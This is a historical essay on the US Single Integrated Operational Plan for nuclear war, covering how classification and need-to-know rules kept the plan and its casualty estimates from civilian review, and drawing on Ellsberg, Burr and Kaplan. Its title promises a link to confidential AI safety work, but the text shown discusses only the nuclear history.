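# Secrecy and the American nuclear war plan: how classification kept errors from review, and what this means for confidential AI safety work

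## The American nuclear war plan and the rules that kept it secret

The Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, was the United States' plan for nuclear war from 1960 to 2003. In it, military planners in Omaha, Nebraska, assigned bombers and missiles to targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies, and set the minute at which each weapon should arrive. Very few people saw the plan. Burr (2007), in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, noted that the government had never declassified any version.

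Historians know about the plan from the papers around it, such as cables, briefings and official histories, many of which the government released only after decades of requests. In those papers, admirals, generals and a White House scientist objected that the plan was far more destructive than its purpose required. The plan went ahead, and much of what they objected to lasted for decades. Whether secrecy was the reason matters to anyone who does dangerous work in private, which now includes AI researchers who withhold results and companies that keep their safety work confidential.

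### Why there was a single plan

Through the 1950s, several American commands planned for nuclear war separately. The most powerful was the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force command in Omaha that ran the long-range bombers and later the land-based missiles. Commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific also had nuclear weapons, and as bombs got smaller, even a fighter-bomber could carry one with the force of a million tons of TNT. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), a briefing for President Kennedy by the heads of the armed services, includes a March 1960 count of the targets firmly scheduled for attack. SAC planned to strike about half of them and the other commands the rest. More than one commander often wanted to strike the same target.

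The Chiefs had tried to sort out the overlap with written instructions, coordination centres in England and Hawaii, and worldwide conferences where the commands compared their plans. A Navy officer who later joined the Omaha staff described the conferences in a 1986 interview, WGBH's *Rivalry Between Military Branches over Nuclear Targeting*. He said that officers went over their targeting together, then went home and checked it off, and that nothing "was really done about it."

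This muddle became a fight over control when the Navy developed its Polaris submarines, which could launch nuclear missiles from under water. The Air Force proposed that SAC take them over, but the Navy and the Army refused. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent (2008) recalled that as an Air Force colonel he had suggested a compromise in which the Navy would keep the submarines, but one joint staff, in Omaha and under SAC's commander, would write a single plan for every service's weapons. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had already called for a "single integrated operational plan" in August 1959 and had wanted SAC's commander to write it, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that obtains and publishes declassified documents.

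Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, took his opposition to President Eisenhower on 11 August 1960. He argued that the Joint Chiefs should control the planning directly, because they would find it very hard to review target lists and plans that another agency had drawn up. Eisenhower sided with Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, who favoured Omaha partly on account of SAC's computers. (That October a Navy inquiry found that SAC used computers for less than 5 percent of its targeting work. Officers did the rest by hand.)

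The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff (JSTPS) dates from 16 August 1960. General Thomas Power directed it while remaining commander of SAC. SAC officers filled most of the posts and, as Burr notes, brought their familiar methods. Burke sent about forty naval officers, though SAC had apparently expected five or six.

### From presidential policy to strike timing sheets

A secret group working for the National Security Council compared three sets of targets: military sites, cities with their industry, and an "optimum mix" of both. It concluded that the United States should prevail in a general war if it targeted the mix, and that each of the other two sets had shortcomings. On 12 February 1960 Eisenhower approved the mix as policy, along with a requirement of at least 75 percent assurance that a weapon would reach each release point. The study became public only in 2014, with the National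 Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs*.

The Joint Chiefs turned this policy into guidance for the planners, which they issued in August 1960 as the National Strategic Targeting and Attack Policy. The planners were to destroy or neutralize the enemy's long-range nuclear forces and main centres of military and government control, and to attack the major cities and their industry. The Chiefs also set how much damage each kind of target should suffer, and those rules were a major reason the number of weapons rose.

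Analysts in Omaha began with more than 80,000 possible targets in a reference file called the Bombing Encyclopedia and cut them to 3,729 installations. They grouped neighbouring installations into "target islands" and chose an aim point on each, which the documents call a designated or desired ground zero (DGZ). They covered all 3,729 installations with 1,060 aim points.

The planners then matched weapons to aim points. They took the forces in their order of arrival, missiles first, then aircraft from forward bases, then aircraft from the United States, and kept adding weapons to an aim point until the calculated chance of delivery reached the level they wanted. Next they set routes and timing. The first crews would bomb the air defences at the edge of enemy territory to open corridors for those behind them. The working rules in *Note From the Secretaries to the JCS* (Blouin and Ingelido,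 1960) required enough time or distance between two bursts to protect the second aircraft from the blast, flash and radiation of the first burst.

Planning ended with a strike timing sheet for each bomber or missile, giving its route and schedule to the target. Burr concludes that the SIOP was essentially a stack of these sheets. Later waves depended on what earlier ones had destroyed, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy that the plan was "designed for execution as a whole" and that leaving parts out carried grave risks.

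When Gates and the Chiefs met in Omaha to consider the finished plan for approval, the Army and Navy were still disputing SAC's assumptions, such as how many bombers would get through and how hard Soviet factories were to destroy. To answer these objections, Kent had reasoned that the plan only allocated the available weapons to aim points, so any argument about what the weapons would do, or whether that was too much or too little, was a separate matter. Power invited the Army and Navy to propose changes to the allocation, accepted all of them, and told Gates that nobody now contested the plan itself. Gates gave the Chiefs one night to think it over, and they approved it in the morning.

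Kent, writing almost fifty years later, dates the meeting to 18 and 19 December 1960, but according to the Chiefs' briefing, they and Gates approved the plan on 2 December. Burr (2020) supports the substance of Kent's account, however. In *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, he calls the first SIOP a "capabilities plan", in which the staff allotted whatever weapons the services had supplied and nobody, military or civilian, was responsible for deciding how many the plan should contain. Classification cannot fully explain why nobody had that responsibility, since the men in the room at Omaha were all allowed to see the plan.

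### The size of SIOP-62

The first version was SIOP-62, named for fiscal year 1962. The National Security Archive takes its totals for the plan from a cable that officers in Omaha sent on 28 April 1961. The full committed force would have used 3,240 weapons against 1,060 aim points, about 151 of them urban-industrial. The alert force alone would have used 1,706 weapons against 725 aim points, including 130 of the urban-industrial ones. Burr cites the Joint Chiefs' estimate that the full attack would have killed more than 200 million people in the Soviet Union and China.

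Crews kept the alert force ready to launch at short notice, before an incoming attack could destroy it. The rest, called the follow-on force, needed hours of preparation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff described fourteen launch options to Kennedy, ranging from the alert force alone to the entire force. These options depended on how much warning there was and did not let a president choose which enemies to attack. A separate provision allowed him to spare the smaller Soviet allies, except for their air defences.

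Papers from the autumn of 1960 give different figures because the staff was still changing the plan. A progress report of 29 October 1960 lists 1,459 weapons and 654 targets for the alert force. The staff's official history lists 1,043 aim points in all, 706 of them in the Soviet Union. The numbers kept changing after the plan was approved, as new missiles arrived and more bombers went on alert. The September 1961 briefing gives 1,685 weapons for the alert force and 3,267 for the full force. A White House memorandum of the same month, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), gives almost 1,500 and about 3,400. These are close to the figures the Pacific commander had used in January, so they may have been out of date. The full-force figures differ by about 5 percent, too little to affect any argument about the plan's scale.

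### Levels, clearances and compartments

Classifying information means officially marking it as too harmful to release and limiting it to approved people. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets the current rules, which have three levels. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the expected damage is "serious", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave". Officials used the same labels in 1960. Nearly every paragraph of the working rules that Blouin and Ingelido circulated ends with a mark showing its own level.

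A clearance is the government's finding, after an investigation, that it can trust a person with information classified up to a given level. A clearance alone does not give that person access to any particular file. Under the need-to-know rule, whoever holds the information must also judge that the person's job requires it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff leave decisions about releasing a joint military staff paper to the originator, the office that produced it.

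Some classified information is kept in a compartment, which is closed even to people with a high clearance unless they are individually admitted. The SIOP's architects created one for the plan, a category called Extremely Sensitive Information (ESI). As its source for this, the National Security Archive cites a cable to Omaha dated 25 November 1960, one week before the Chiefs approved the plan.

Later rulebooks show roughly how the category worked. The Department of Defense's *Application of Special Eligibility and Clearance Requirements in the SIOP-ESI Program* (1978), which covered contractors' employees, required more than a Top Secret clearance. Applicants and their spouses had to be American citizens. Investigators carried out a special background check, and any reasonable doubt counted against admission. Military departments and defence agencies had to send each request to the chairman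 of the Joint Chiefs, who alone could make exceptions to the basic requirements. The Chiefs' main instruction on safeguarding the SIOP was available only to people with a need to know.

The Air Force's *Safeguarding the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP)* (1994) describes how offices handled extremely sensitive information (ESI). ESI was divided into numbered categories, and an officer could have access to some but not others. Commanders who had to carry out the plan had access because of their posts. They could delegate the power to grant access, but only to officials who already had access to the relevant categories. Clerks stored ESI papers separately from other secrets, and each major command reported every year how many people it had granted access.

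The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff's official history of SIOP-63, the second version of the plan, was Top Secret, but its introduction states that it contains no ESI. Even a reader with the highest ordinary clearance was therefore reading an edited account of how the plan came about.

Need-to-know protects secrets well, because a spy or a careless officer can give away only what he has seen, but it is much less suited to finding mistakes. An outsider who suspects an error has to convince the holders of the information that his job requires seeing it. For the SIOP, those holders were the organisations that had written and approved the plan. The Department of Defense has since dealt with this problem for its special access programs, one kind of compartment. Under a 2013 instruction, eligible employees with assigned audit, investigative or oversight duties automatically count as having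 a need to know.

### Who may classify and who may declassify

Under Obama's order, only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials designated by the President, and others with a written delegation may classify something for the first time. Far more people classify by copying or summarising classified papers. They need no special authority to do this, but must carry the original markings over to the new paper. Officials may not classify information to hide violations of law, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. If there is significant doubt whether something needs classifying, it should stay unclassified. The 1978 rule on access to SIOP material instead resolved doubt in favour of secrecy.

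The official who classified a document can declassify it, as can that person's successor or supervisor, if they have classification authority, and others with a written delegation. People with authorised access who think a marking is improper are supposed to challenge it. Members of the public can request a review of a particular document and appeal a refusal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. In 2009 that panel made the Defense Department release more of the early SIOP histories, which revealed the figure of 1,043 aim points. The panel's rulings bind the whole government, and agencies can appeal only to the President. But the panel is slow. *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), from ISOO, the office that oversees the classification system, puts the backlog at over 1,200 appeals, more than half of which exist because an agency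 missed its own deadline.

### The main versions

New versions of the plan did not always reflect new thinking. The Navy officer whom WGBH interviewed returned to Omaha in 1973 as the staff's deputy director, asked for the guidance, and received the same sheet of paper he had filed in 1960, with his pen marks on it. He concluded that the guidance had never basically changed. That overstates it, because the Joint Chiefs wrote more detailed guidance for SIOP-63, but his account suggests that much of the original survived thirteen years of revision. The planners later dropped the fiscal year from the name, so SIOP-4 is newer than SIOP-63.

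- **SIOP-62.** The Joint Chiefs and Gates approved it on 2 December 1960. It took effect in April 1961, on the 1st according to the National Security Archive and on the 15th according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
- **SIOP-63.** In force from 1 August 1962, with five attack options in place of one massive strike. It shaped American planning until the mid-1970s.
- **SIOP-4.** In force by 1972, when the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff was already on revisions L and M.
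- **SIOP-5.** It replaced SIOP-4 in the second half of the 1970s, after new guidance in 1974 had called for limited options as well as major strikes.
- **The cuts of 1991.** Planners reduced the target list as the Cold War ended, the period in which, by Burr's account, civilians first reviewed the plan thoroughly.
- **The change of name in 2003.** The SIOP became Operations Plan (OPLAN) 8044. The secrecy category outlived the old name: GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, lists a Navy instruction of 2020 on "Nuclear Command and Control Extremely Sensitive Information" that also covers the old SIOP material.

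## How the plan was kept from officials entitled to see it

Need-to-know rules let the planners who wrote the SIOP decide who could read it, and they could turn away some of their own superiors. Keeping a war plan from the Soviet Union is ordinary military prudence, but planners who keep it from the Secretary of Defense, whose job includes approving it, are protecting themselves from his oversight. These two kinds of secrecy are easy to confuse because both use the same stamps, safes and clearances.

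One way to judge whether a paper was withheld for security reasons is to ask whether showing it to that particular reader would have helped the enemy. If not, whoever withheld it was protecting something else, such as a budget, a policy or their freedom to act as they chose.

The Vietnam War provides a fairly clear example. Daniel Ellsberg had worked on nuclear war plans at RAND, a research institute funded mainly by the Air Force, and in 1971 he gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war. He told The Massachusetts Review that President Nixon had a secret plan to end the war on acceptable terms, and that Nixon had explained it, including its threats, to the government in Hanoi. Only the American public did not know, and Ellsberg thought it would have found the plan too reckless or costly to allow. Publishing the plan would have told Hanoi nothing new about it, but might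 still have weakened Nixon's bargaining position, since Hanoi would have seen Americans recoil. Egil Krogh, the chief of the White House "Plumbers", a unit that pursued leaks, went further, telling the judge at his sentencing that he saw the president's freedom to pursue his chosen foreign policy as the essence of national security. On that definition any effective critic helps the enemy, so asking whether a disclosure would help the enemy no longer separates dangerous disclosures from criticism. That test works only if "help" means giving an adversary something it could use, such as a bomber's route.

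### Three hard cases

Planners could reasonably worry about showing papers even to a cleared Secretary of Defense, because a senior official's papers are rarely read only by him. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, Ellsberg (2009) recalled that in the spring of 1961, when he was a consultant, a White House aide named Robert Komer showed him a sheet headed "For the President's Eyes Only". He explained that in practice this marking meant a handful of readers instead of scores or hundreds. Later, in the Pentagon, he often read "Eyes Only" cables addressed to neither him nor his boss. A paper meant for the Secretary could therefore have reached people whom the planners had never approved. That risk was a good reason to show him the paper in a closed room and take it away afterwards, but not to hide its existence from him.

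An aide who might leak is a harder case, and Ellsberg was one. According to Undark, he planned to release his nuclear papers after the reaction to the Vietnam ones had died down, and gave them to his brother Harry to hide. In the documentary *An Ordinary Insanity* (2026), Harry buries them at a local dump and marks the place with an old stove. A tropical storm then moved the stove down the hill, and nearly a year of searching failed to find the papers. The documentary describes thousands of documents, but in a 2017 Democracy Now! interview, *The Doomsday Machine*, Ellsberg said he had copied essentially his notes, with some verbatim excerpts and no complete plans. On either account, nuclear secrets were lost at a dump, so a security officer who had barred him in 1961 would have been right about the risk.

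Some parts of the plan would have been more useful to a Soviet reader than others. Flight routes would have helped air defences shoot down bombers, but a general rule that war with Russia also meant attacking China would have helped much less. Doubts about one aide are also a reason to exclude only him, since the president can send someone else.

Secrecy about the satellite photographs of Soviet missile sites had a sound purpose, but it still misled people on the American side. Ellsberg told The Real News Network that full satellite coverage in September 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles. The month before, he had heard in Omaha that General Power, SAC's commander, believed there were a thousand. If the Soviets had learned what the cameras could see, they could have hidden their missiles, and each additional person given access made that more likely. But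 most RAND analysts held only Top Secret clearances, and the satellite programme was in a compartment above that, so they went on planning against a large missile force that did not exist.

Ellsberg had no clearance for the new estimate either. Someone in the Pentagon broke the rules to tell him, and he kept it from RAND because he and his colleagues would have lost their access. Passing on the number alone might not have helped. In his book he wrote that it was credible only to people who knew about a kind of information that most specialists did not suspect existed. His memory of the older estimates may be less reliable. He put the CIA's 1961 figure at well over a hundred, but the journalist Thomas Powers gives fifty for that June's national intelligence estimate in his review of the book for The New York Review of Books.

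### Deep and shallow secrets

Most of the RAND analysts could not ask for the satellite evidence because they did not know it existed. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) calls this a deep secret, one whose very existence is hidden by a small group of similarly placed officials. Outsiders know that a shallow secret exists, but not what it contains.

Pozen took the distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who in 1988 applied it to private dealings. If a boss holds a closed meeting about an employee's performance, the employee can ask what happened there if she hears about the meeting, but vigilance won't help her if she never does. Scheppele concluded that deep secrets are presumptively unjust. *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010), a post on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted, applies the idea to people who request government records, who have difficulty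 asking for information they don't know exists. A Secretary of Defense has the same difficulty despite his authority.

Pozen replaces the sharp division with a scale for government secrets. A secret's depth depends on how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. He imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. Intelligence officers from one agency probably share a background and a habit of concealment. If a few Justice Department lawyers learn of the plot, they will probably object, because their main duty is to enforce the law, and they may take their objections to other officials. Telling even a few people of a different sort can therefore change what the government does.

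Something similar happened on a limited scale in Omaha, where Admiral Burke sent naval officers to join SAC's planners. The Navy had different interests from SAC's, and it became one of the plan's chief critics. The plan was therefore less secret inside the armed services than in the civilian offices above them.

Whether the plan was a deep secret also depends on how broadly one describes it, and Pozen points out that hardly any secret is deep if the description is broad enough. Every Secretary of Defense knew that the United States had plans for nuclear war, even if he did not know which document contained them.

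### The Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan

According to Ellsberg, that document was the Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan (JSCP), the Joint Chiefs' guidance on how commanders should use the forces they already had. Before the SIOP, its Annex C set out the plan for nuclear war. Ellsberg (2017) describes reading the JSCP in a chapter of *The Doomsday Machine*. He began to learn about the war plans in 1959 and 1960, while studying nuclear command and control for Admiral Harry Felt, the Pacific commander, who allowed Ellsberg's team to "talk to anyone, see anything" in that field.

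In Powers's retelling, the Joint Chiefs ordered that neither the Secretary of Defense nor the civilians in his office should see the plan or even learn the document's name. This was still the case when Kennedy's officials arrived in January 1961. The Secretary outranks the Chiefs and could have overruled a refusal to show him the document, but only if he knew it existed. If he had asked generally for "the war plans", officers would have decided which papers he meant.

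If the account is right, the Chiefs' order clearly fails the test. A young civilian consultant had already read the plan in the Pacific, so letting the Secretary read it too would have given the Soviet Union nothing. Powers gives three reasons for the secrecy, none of them about spies: rivalry between the services, the technical complexity of the plan, and General Curtis LeMay's wish to decide for himself when to attack Russia and what to hit. The third fits the 1950s better than 1960, when General Thomas Power had already replaced LeMay at SAC.

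The JSCP mattered because of how it defined general war. It called for the full nuclear attack whenever American and Soviet forces fought each other directly, however trivial the cause, according to *The Wizards of Armageddon*, Fred Kaplan's 1983 history of the nuclear strategists, as quoted in Foreign Policy in Focus' *Daniel Ellsberg Was a Hero Long Before the Pentagon Papers*. Ellsberg put the threshold at forces larger than a brigade, which is a few thousand soldiers. A Secretary who did not know this could have approved a plan for "general war" without realising that a clash on the road to Berlin might count as one.

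Ellsberg lobbied officials across Washington to change the definition, and the next year's JSCP did change. Kaplan notes that the president and nearly all his security advisers already wanted stronger non-nuclear forces, so the people Ellsberg was telling had their own reasons to act.

The claim about the Chiefs' order rests on Ellsberg's memory. When Powers read Ellsberg's book, he found page after page almost word for word in his notes from eight or ten hours of interviews with Ellsberg in 1986. The story had stayed the same for three decades, so later embellishment is unlikely, but Ellsberg could still have been mistaken in 1961. Kaplan's book supports his account of what the JSCP required, though it may itself draw on Ellsberg. If a copy of the order survives, it would settle the matter.

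Ellsberg's part in revising the plans is much better documented. His website's page *Basic National Security Policy (BNSP)* (2017) includes his May 1961 draft of new policy, a redacted copy that the Joint Chiefs declassified in 1983, and his notes, which he wrote in 1961 and typed up in 1976. UMass Amherst's *Relation of current plans and posture to proposed requirements, ca. 1961* describes a companion paper in which he explained why he thought existing plans had to change. Burr also published a cable of 9 May 1961 in which the Joint Chiefs sent their commanders a memorandum that Ellsberg had drafted for Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense. These papers show that Ellsberg knew the subject and had access to it, but they cannot establish what earlier Secretaries had never seen.

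Powers also makes the broader claim that presidents and Secretaries of Defense had been out of the loop for fifteen years and that none of Kennedy's people had heard of the SIOP. The first part is wrong for the SIOP, which Secretary Gates had approved. President Eisenhower received a report on it and, according to the National Security Archive, said that it "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". The second part could have been true for only a couple of weeks after the inauguration if SAC briefed the new Secretary, Robert McNamara, on 3 February 1961, as the history website Weapons and Warfare says without giving a source.

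Ellsberg's own testimony also limits how much the secrecy can explain. He told Democracy Now! that Eisenhower had ordered there to be only one plan for fighting the Soviet Union, an all-out one, because any plan for a limited war would have let the Army ask for enormous numbers of divisions. The president almost certainly knew about a policy he had set himself. A narrower but still serious claim remains, that Secretaries of Defense before 1961 may never have seen the document that turned this policy into instructions for commanders.

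### Withholding a plan that people know about

Even when an official knows that a plan exists, its holders can refuse to hand it over. Ellsberg told Democracy Now! that even the Joint Chiefs "couldn't really get the targets out of General LeMay" at SAC. If he was right, a subordinate command was withholding targets from the body that issued its guidance. Ellsberg was again speaking from memory, and he must have been describing mainly the years before the joint staff existed, since the Chiefs reviewed SIOP-62 with Gates before approving it. Congress also met with refusals.

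A briefing is a more polite way to withhold a plan, because the official leaves thinking he has seen it when the briefer has chosen what to include. General Thomas White, the Air Force Chief of Staff, led the February 1961 presentation to McNamara, using many charts and statistics. According to Weapons and Warfare, McNamara immediately spotted how much of the destruction was duplicated, so a briefing does not always hide a plan's faults from a quick listener. That September, General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, briefed Kennedy. The National Security Archive notes that he defended the plan, which Army, Navy and Marine leaders had criticised as too inflexible. Kennedy therefore heard the case for the plan from the head of the body that had approved it. SAC briefed Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, in 1970.

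Officials can also miss part of a plan because its holders answer only the question they are asked. When Ellsberg drafted a question about deaths in the Soviet Union and China, the Joint Chiefs promptly gave figures for those two countries, and it took a second question to learn about deaths elsewhere. The Chiefs were not being evasive, because Ellsberg had deliberately worded the first question narrowly. But an official who did not know that fallout would also kill people in neutral countries would have had no reason to ask the second.

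A plan can be so detailed that even someone holding a copy cannot understand it as a whole. Nobody could judge the whole attack by leafing through the SIOP's strike timing sheets. SIOP-63 was even harder to judge because, according to Burr, it allowed as many as 4,000 different courses of action. Robert Norris's review of Ellsberg's book for the Arms Control Association includes the argument that the real strategy takes shape when planners convert policy into action, whatever an administration decides. Only the few people who do that work know the details.

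In his introduction to the National Security Archive's collection on the first SIOP, Burr wrote that it was "even possible that no civilian official has actually seen the SIOP". This seems to conflict with his later account of a thorough civilian review at the end of the Cold War. Both can be true if the reviewers worked from target lists and guidance without reading the sheets for individual weapons. A busy Secretary of Defense would have had little use for those sheets, which would have been extremely useful to an enemy. He needed independent people to read them for him and explain what they meant as a whole, and excluding such people is much harder to defend than withholding the sheets from him.

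### Who could order a launch

The government also kept secret who could set the plan in motion. By Ellsberg's account, Eisenhower had authorised regional commanders to launch nuclear weapons if they lost contact with Washington or if the president was incapacitated. The public believed that a launch order had to come from the president, but Ellsberg said in a radio interview published by KMUW (2017) that this "was always a myth", or at least had been since the late 1950s. Eisenhower had suffered a heart attack and a stroke in office, and without an arrangement of this kind, a single bomb on Washington could have paralysed the American response.

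In the Pacific, Ellsberg learned that Admiral Felt had passed this authority further down his own command, under similar conditions. Radio and cable contact between Washington and Hawaii failed about once a day on average, as did contact between Hawaii and the western Pacific. An outage during a crisis like the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis could have left a fairly junior commander believing that the decision was his.

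Burr's account of SIOP-63 supports what Ellsberg says about Eisenhower's delegation. Burr writes that commanders in the field had "predelegated authority" to launch if central control broke down. The evidence for Felt's further delegation and the daily outages is Ellsberg's memory of his Pacific study.

Secrecy about the delegation only partly passes the test. An enemy who knew which headquarters held the authority, and under what conditions, could have attacked those headquarters first. But disclosing only that authority had been delegated could have helped deter an attack, because a Soviet leader who knew that destroying Washington would not prevent retaliation had less reason to try it. In *An Ordinary Insanity* Ellsberg said that officials kept the arrangement from the public "so as not to worry them". They might also have feared alarming Moscow, since having more people able to order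 a nuclear strike meant more ways for a war to start by mistake.

Neither worry applied to McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser. When Ellsberg briefed him in January 1961, this point particularly caught his attention, and Ellsberg remembered him as shocked. Bundy had only just taken office, so people may not have been deliberately hiding it from him. Kennedy then renewed the delegation.

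## Estimates of how many people the plan would kill

Between 1958 and 1963, American officials repeatedly calculated how many people a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union and China would kill. Most of their combined totals for the two countries lie between about 140 million and 325 million. One count that included the rest of the world came to about 600 million. Most of the differences between the estimates have ordinary causes, such as the size of the attack or how long after it deaths were counted. But officials who had one estimate often could not get another, and some Air Force planners believed that nobody had ever made one.

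### The Net Evaluation Subcommittee

The most regular estimates came from the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small group under the National Security Council. Each year its staff imagined a war with the Soviet Union and estimated the "net" result, meaning what each side would lose in people, industry and armed forces. The subcommittee began in 1955 with the effects of a Soviet attack, and the next year it was told to study the American attack in detail too. In *The End of Victory* (2022), the historian Edward Kaplan treats it as the council's most secret deliberative body.

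The president and the council heard the results at a briefing, and hardly anyone else knew the group existed. According to the National Security Archive, newspapers printed its name only once, in 1956, when they reported a plane crash that had killed one of its deputy directors. The reports did not explain what the group did.

The 1958 study assumed that the Soviet Union struck first, in 1961, and that American bombers and missiles then attacked military sites and every city of more than 25,000 people. The staff calculated that 71 million people in the Soviet bloc and China would die at once and 196 million within thirty days. Fifty million Americans would die too. Eisenhower told the council that there was "a human limit" to the devastation people could endure, and asked for a study of alternatives.

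The resulting study recommended an "optimum mix" of targets. Lieutenant General Thomas Hickey, the staff director, wrote it with his staff and kept it from regular members of the subcommittee, including the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and the head of civil defence. They calculated that attacking these targets would cause casualties among more than 35 percent of the Soviet population and 15 percent of the Chinese. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, took this to include about 100 million Chinese dead. The National Security Archive found in the planning staff's history that the Joint Chiefs then instructed the planners in Omaha to strike cities and industry until they reached the level of destruction in Hickey's study. The policy therefore entailed enormous numbers of deaths before the planners had assigned any weapons.

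The subcommittee first briefed Kennedy on 20 July 1961, during the crisis over Berlin. That year's scenario was a Soviet surprise attack in the autumn of 1963 that began with submarines firing missiles at SAC's bases. In the scenario, 67 million people in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China were dead a month after the American retaliation. Between 48 and 71 million Americans died outright. It may have been after this briefing that Kennedy said to Dean Rusk, his Secretary of State, "And we call ourselves the human race."

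### The briefings on SIOP-62

The planning staff in Omaha made its own estimates of how many people the SIOP would kill. Historians know them from Admiral Burke's papers, which the researchers Fred Kaplan and David Rosenberg read and took notes on when the Navy briefly opened them in 1981. Kaplan reported that the alert force would have killed 175 million Russians and Chinese, and the full force 285 million, with 40 million more injured. He put the explosive power of the full force at 7,847 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), more than three and a half times that of the alert force. The full force would have killed only about 60 percent more people, probably because the alert force alone would already have hit most of the urban-industrial targets. When the National Security Archive published its collection on the first SIOP, the government had released no document with fatality estimates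 for the plan, so other historians could not check Kaplan's notes.

Visitors to the briefings saw such estimates on charts. Kaplan, relying on interviews, wrote that General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, noticed that the first attack would kill tens of millions of Chinese. Shoup asked General Power whether the plan could leave China out if China was not fighting. Power said he hoped nobody would think of that, "because it would really screw up the plan." Shoup replied that a plan to kill millions of Chinese in somebody else's war was not a good plan and was "not the American way."

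John Rubel, a Pentagon research official who later wrote a book about the plan, *Doomsday Delayed*, remembered a similar exchange. Ellsberg printed Rubel's account in his own book, and The Real News Network reproduced it. In Rubel's account, one officer showed a chart of Soviet deaths from fallout alone, which levelled off at about 100 million out of a population he put at 175 million. Another officer showed the same kind of chart for China, which levelled off at 300 million. Someone asked what would happen if this was not China's war, and Power gave almost the same answer as in Kaplan's version.

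Rubel's numbers are the hardest to believe. They imply 400 million deaths from fallout alone, far more than the 285 million deaths in Kaplan's notes. Rubel also gives the Soviet population as 175 million, well below the true figure. Kaplan gives the same number for deaths from the alert force, so Rubel may have mixed up two charts. Ellsberg, retelling Shoup's objection, gave another number for the Chinese dead, 100 million.

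Shoup also put his objection in writing, so the evidence for it does not depend on anyone's memory. In a paper that the Joint Chiefs circulated on 11 February 1961, he complained that the plan attacked a single list of countries without distinguishing between them. The policy Eisenhower had approved in 1959 called for force against China only "as necessary". Shoup wanted precise provisions for routinely withholding strikes.

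McNamara had visited Omaha a week earlier, on 4 February. The Navy's chief representative there, Vice Admiral Edward Parker, cabled Burke that the new Secretary was especially concerned about the expected damage to China, the Soviet Union and the satellite countries, and thought the fallout could be "fantastic".

### Ellsberg's question

Ellsberg apparently didn't know of any of these figures when he drafted his question for the Joint Chiefs that spring. Officers he worked with in Air Force planning were convinced that no one had ever calculated how many people the whole plan would kill. He told Democracy Now! that they had exact numbers for targets and aircraft but "not victims."

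Ellsberg wanted the question to embarrass the Chiefs. If they had to admit that they had no estimate, or improvised one that was obviously too low, the Secretary of Defense could more easily make them accept the new guidance he had just drafted for the Secretary. He asked only about the Soviet Union and China so that the Chiefs could not plead for time to work out the deaths in other countries, such as Albania. He had meant the question to come from the Secretary, but the White House took it up and Komer sent it in Kennedy's name.

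The Chiefs answered within about a week with a graph. It showed deaths rising in a straight line from 275 million at the start to 325 million after six months, as injuries and fallout killed more people. Ellsberg then asked about the whole world, and they replied just as quickly with a table. It added roughly 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe and at least 100 million in mostly neutral countries nearby, such as Finland, Austria, Afghanistan, India and Japan. Fallout might kill another 100 million in Western Europe, depending on the wind. Ellsberg put the total at roughly 600 million, all from American weapons. Without the deaths in Western Europe, his figures add up to about 525 million.

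The speed of the replies shows that the Chiefs' staff either had the estimates already or could produce them quickly. Ellsberg's friends, who worked as nuclear war planners, were wrong. Secrecy had kept the casualty figures from officers who worked on the attack but not from the men who approved it. "The shock was to realize that the Joint Chiefs knew," Ellsberg said in a profile on the history website Bunk. He had supposed that his opponents had not thought through the consequences, in which case a number might have changed their minds, but they supplied it without embarrassment.

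As far as historians know, the government has never declassified either reply. WhoWhatWhy's *Daniel Ellsberg on Nuclear War* explains that Ellsberg rebuilt this history from notes and memory because his own papers were lost. His figures for the Soviet Union and China have some outside support. In Kaplan's notes, the dead and injured from the full force add up to 325 million, the same as the six-month total on Ellsberg's graph. The two figures would match if all the injured eventually died. The match could also be a coincidence, or Ellsberg could have gotten the number from Kaplan's 1983 book. The only source for the total of 600 million is Ellsberg's memory.

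### The Chiefs' answer to Dean Acheson

The Joint Chiefs soon answered a similar question, this time in a document that is public. Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State who was reviewing Berlin policy for the White House, asked what a war would do to American, European and Soviet civil society. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Berlin Contingency Planning* (1961), dated 26 June, estimated that the alert force would cause casualties among 37 percent of the Soviet population and the full force among 54 percent. The figures for China were 10 and 16 percent.

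Burr converted these percentages into numbers of people in a 2011 post on Unredacted. He estimated that the full force would kill 108 million Soviets and 104 million Chinese, and added the Chiefs' own figure of 2.6 million Poles. His Soviet figure should have been 117 million, which is 54 percent of the 217 million people he assumed. He also wrote of people killed, whereas the Chiefs wrote of "casualties", which normally includes the injured. White House staff took the word to mean deaths, but the Chiefs did not define it.

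The Chiefs counted the effects of fallout for only 72 hours and assumed 60 percent shielding, presumably from buildings and shelters. Both choices lowered the estimate. But they also assumed that no American weapons would be lost before launch and that at least one would reach every aim point, which raised it.

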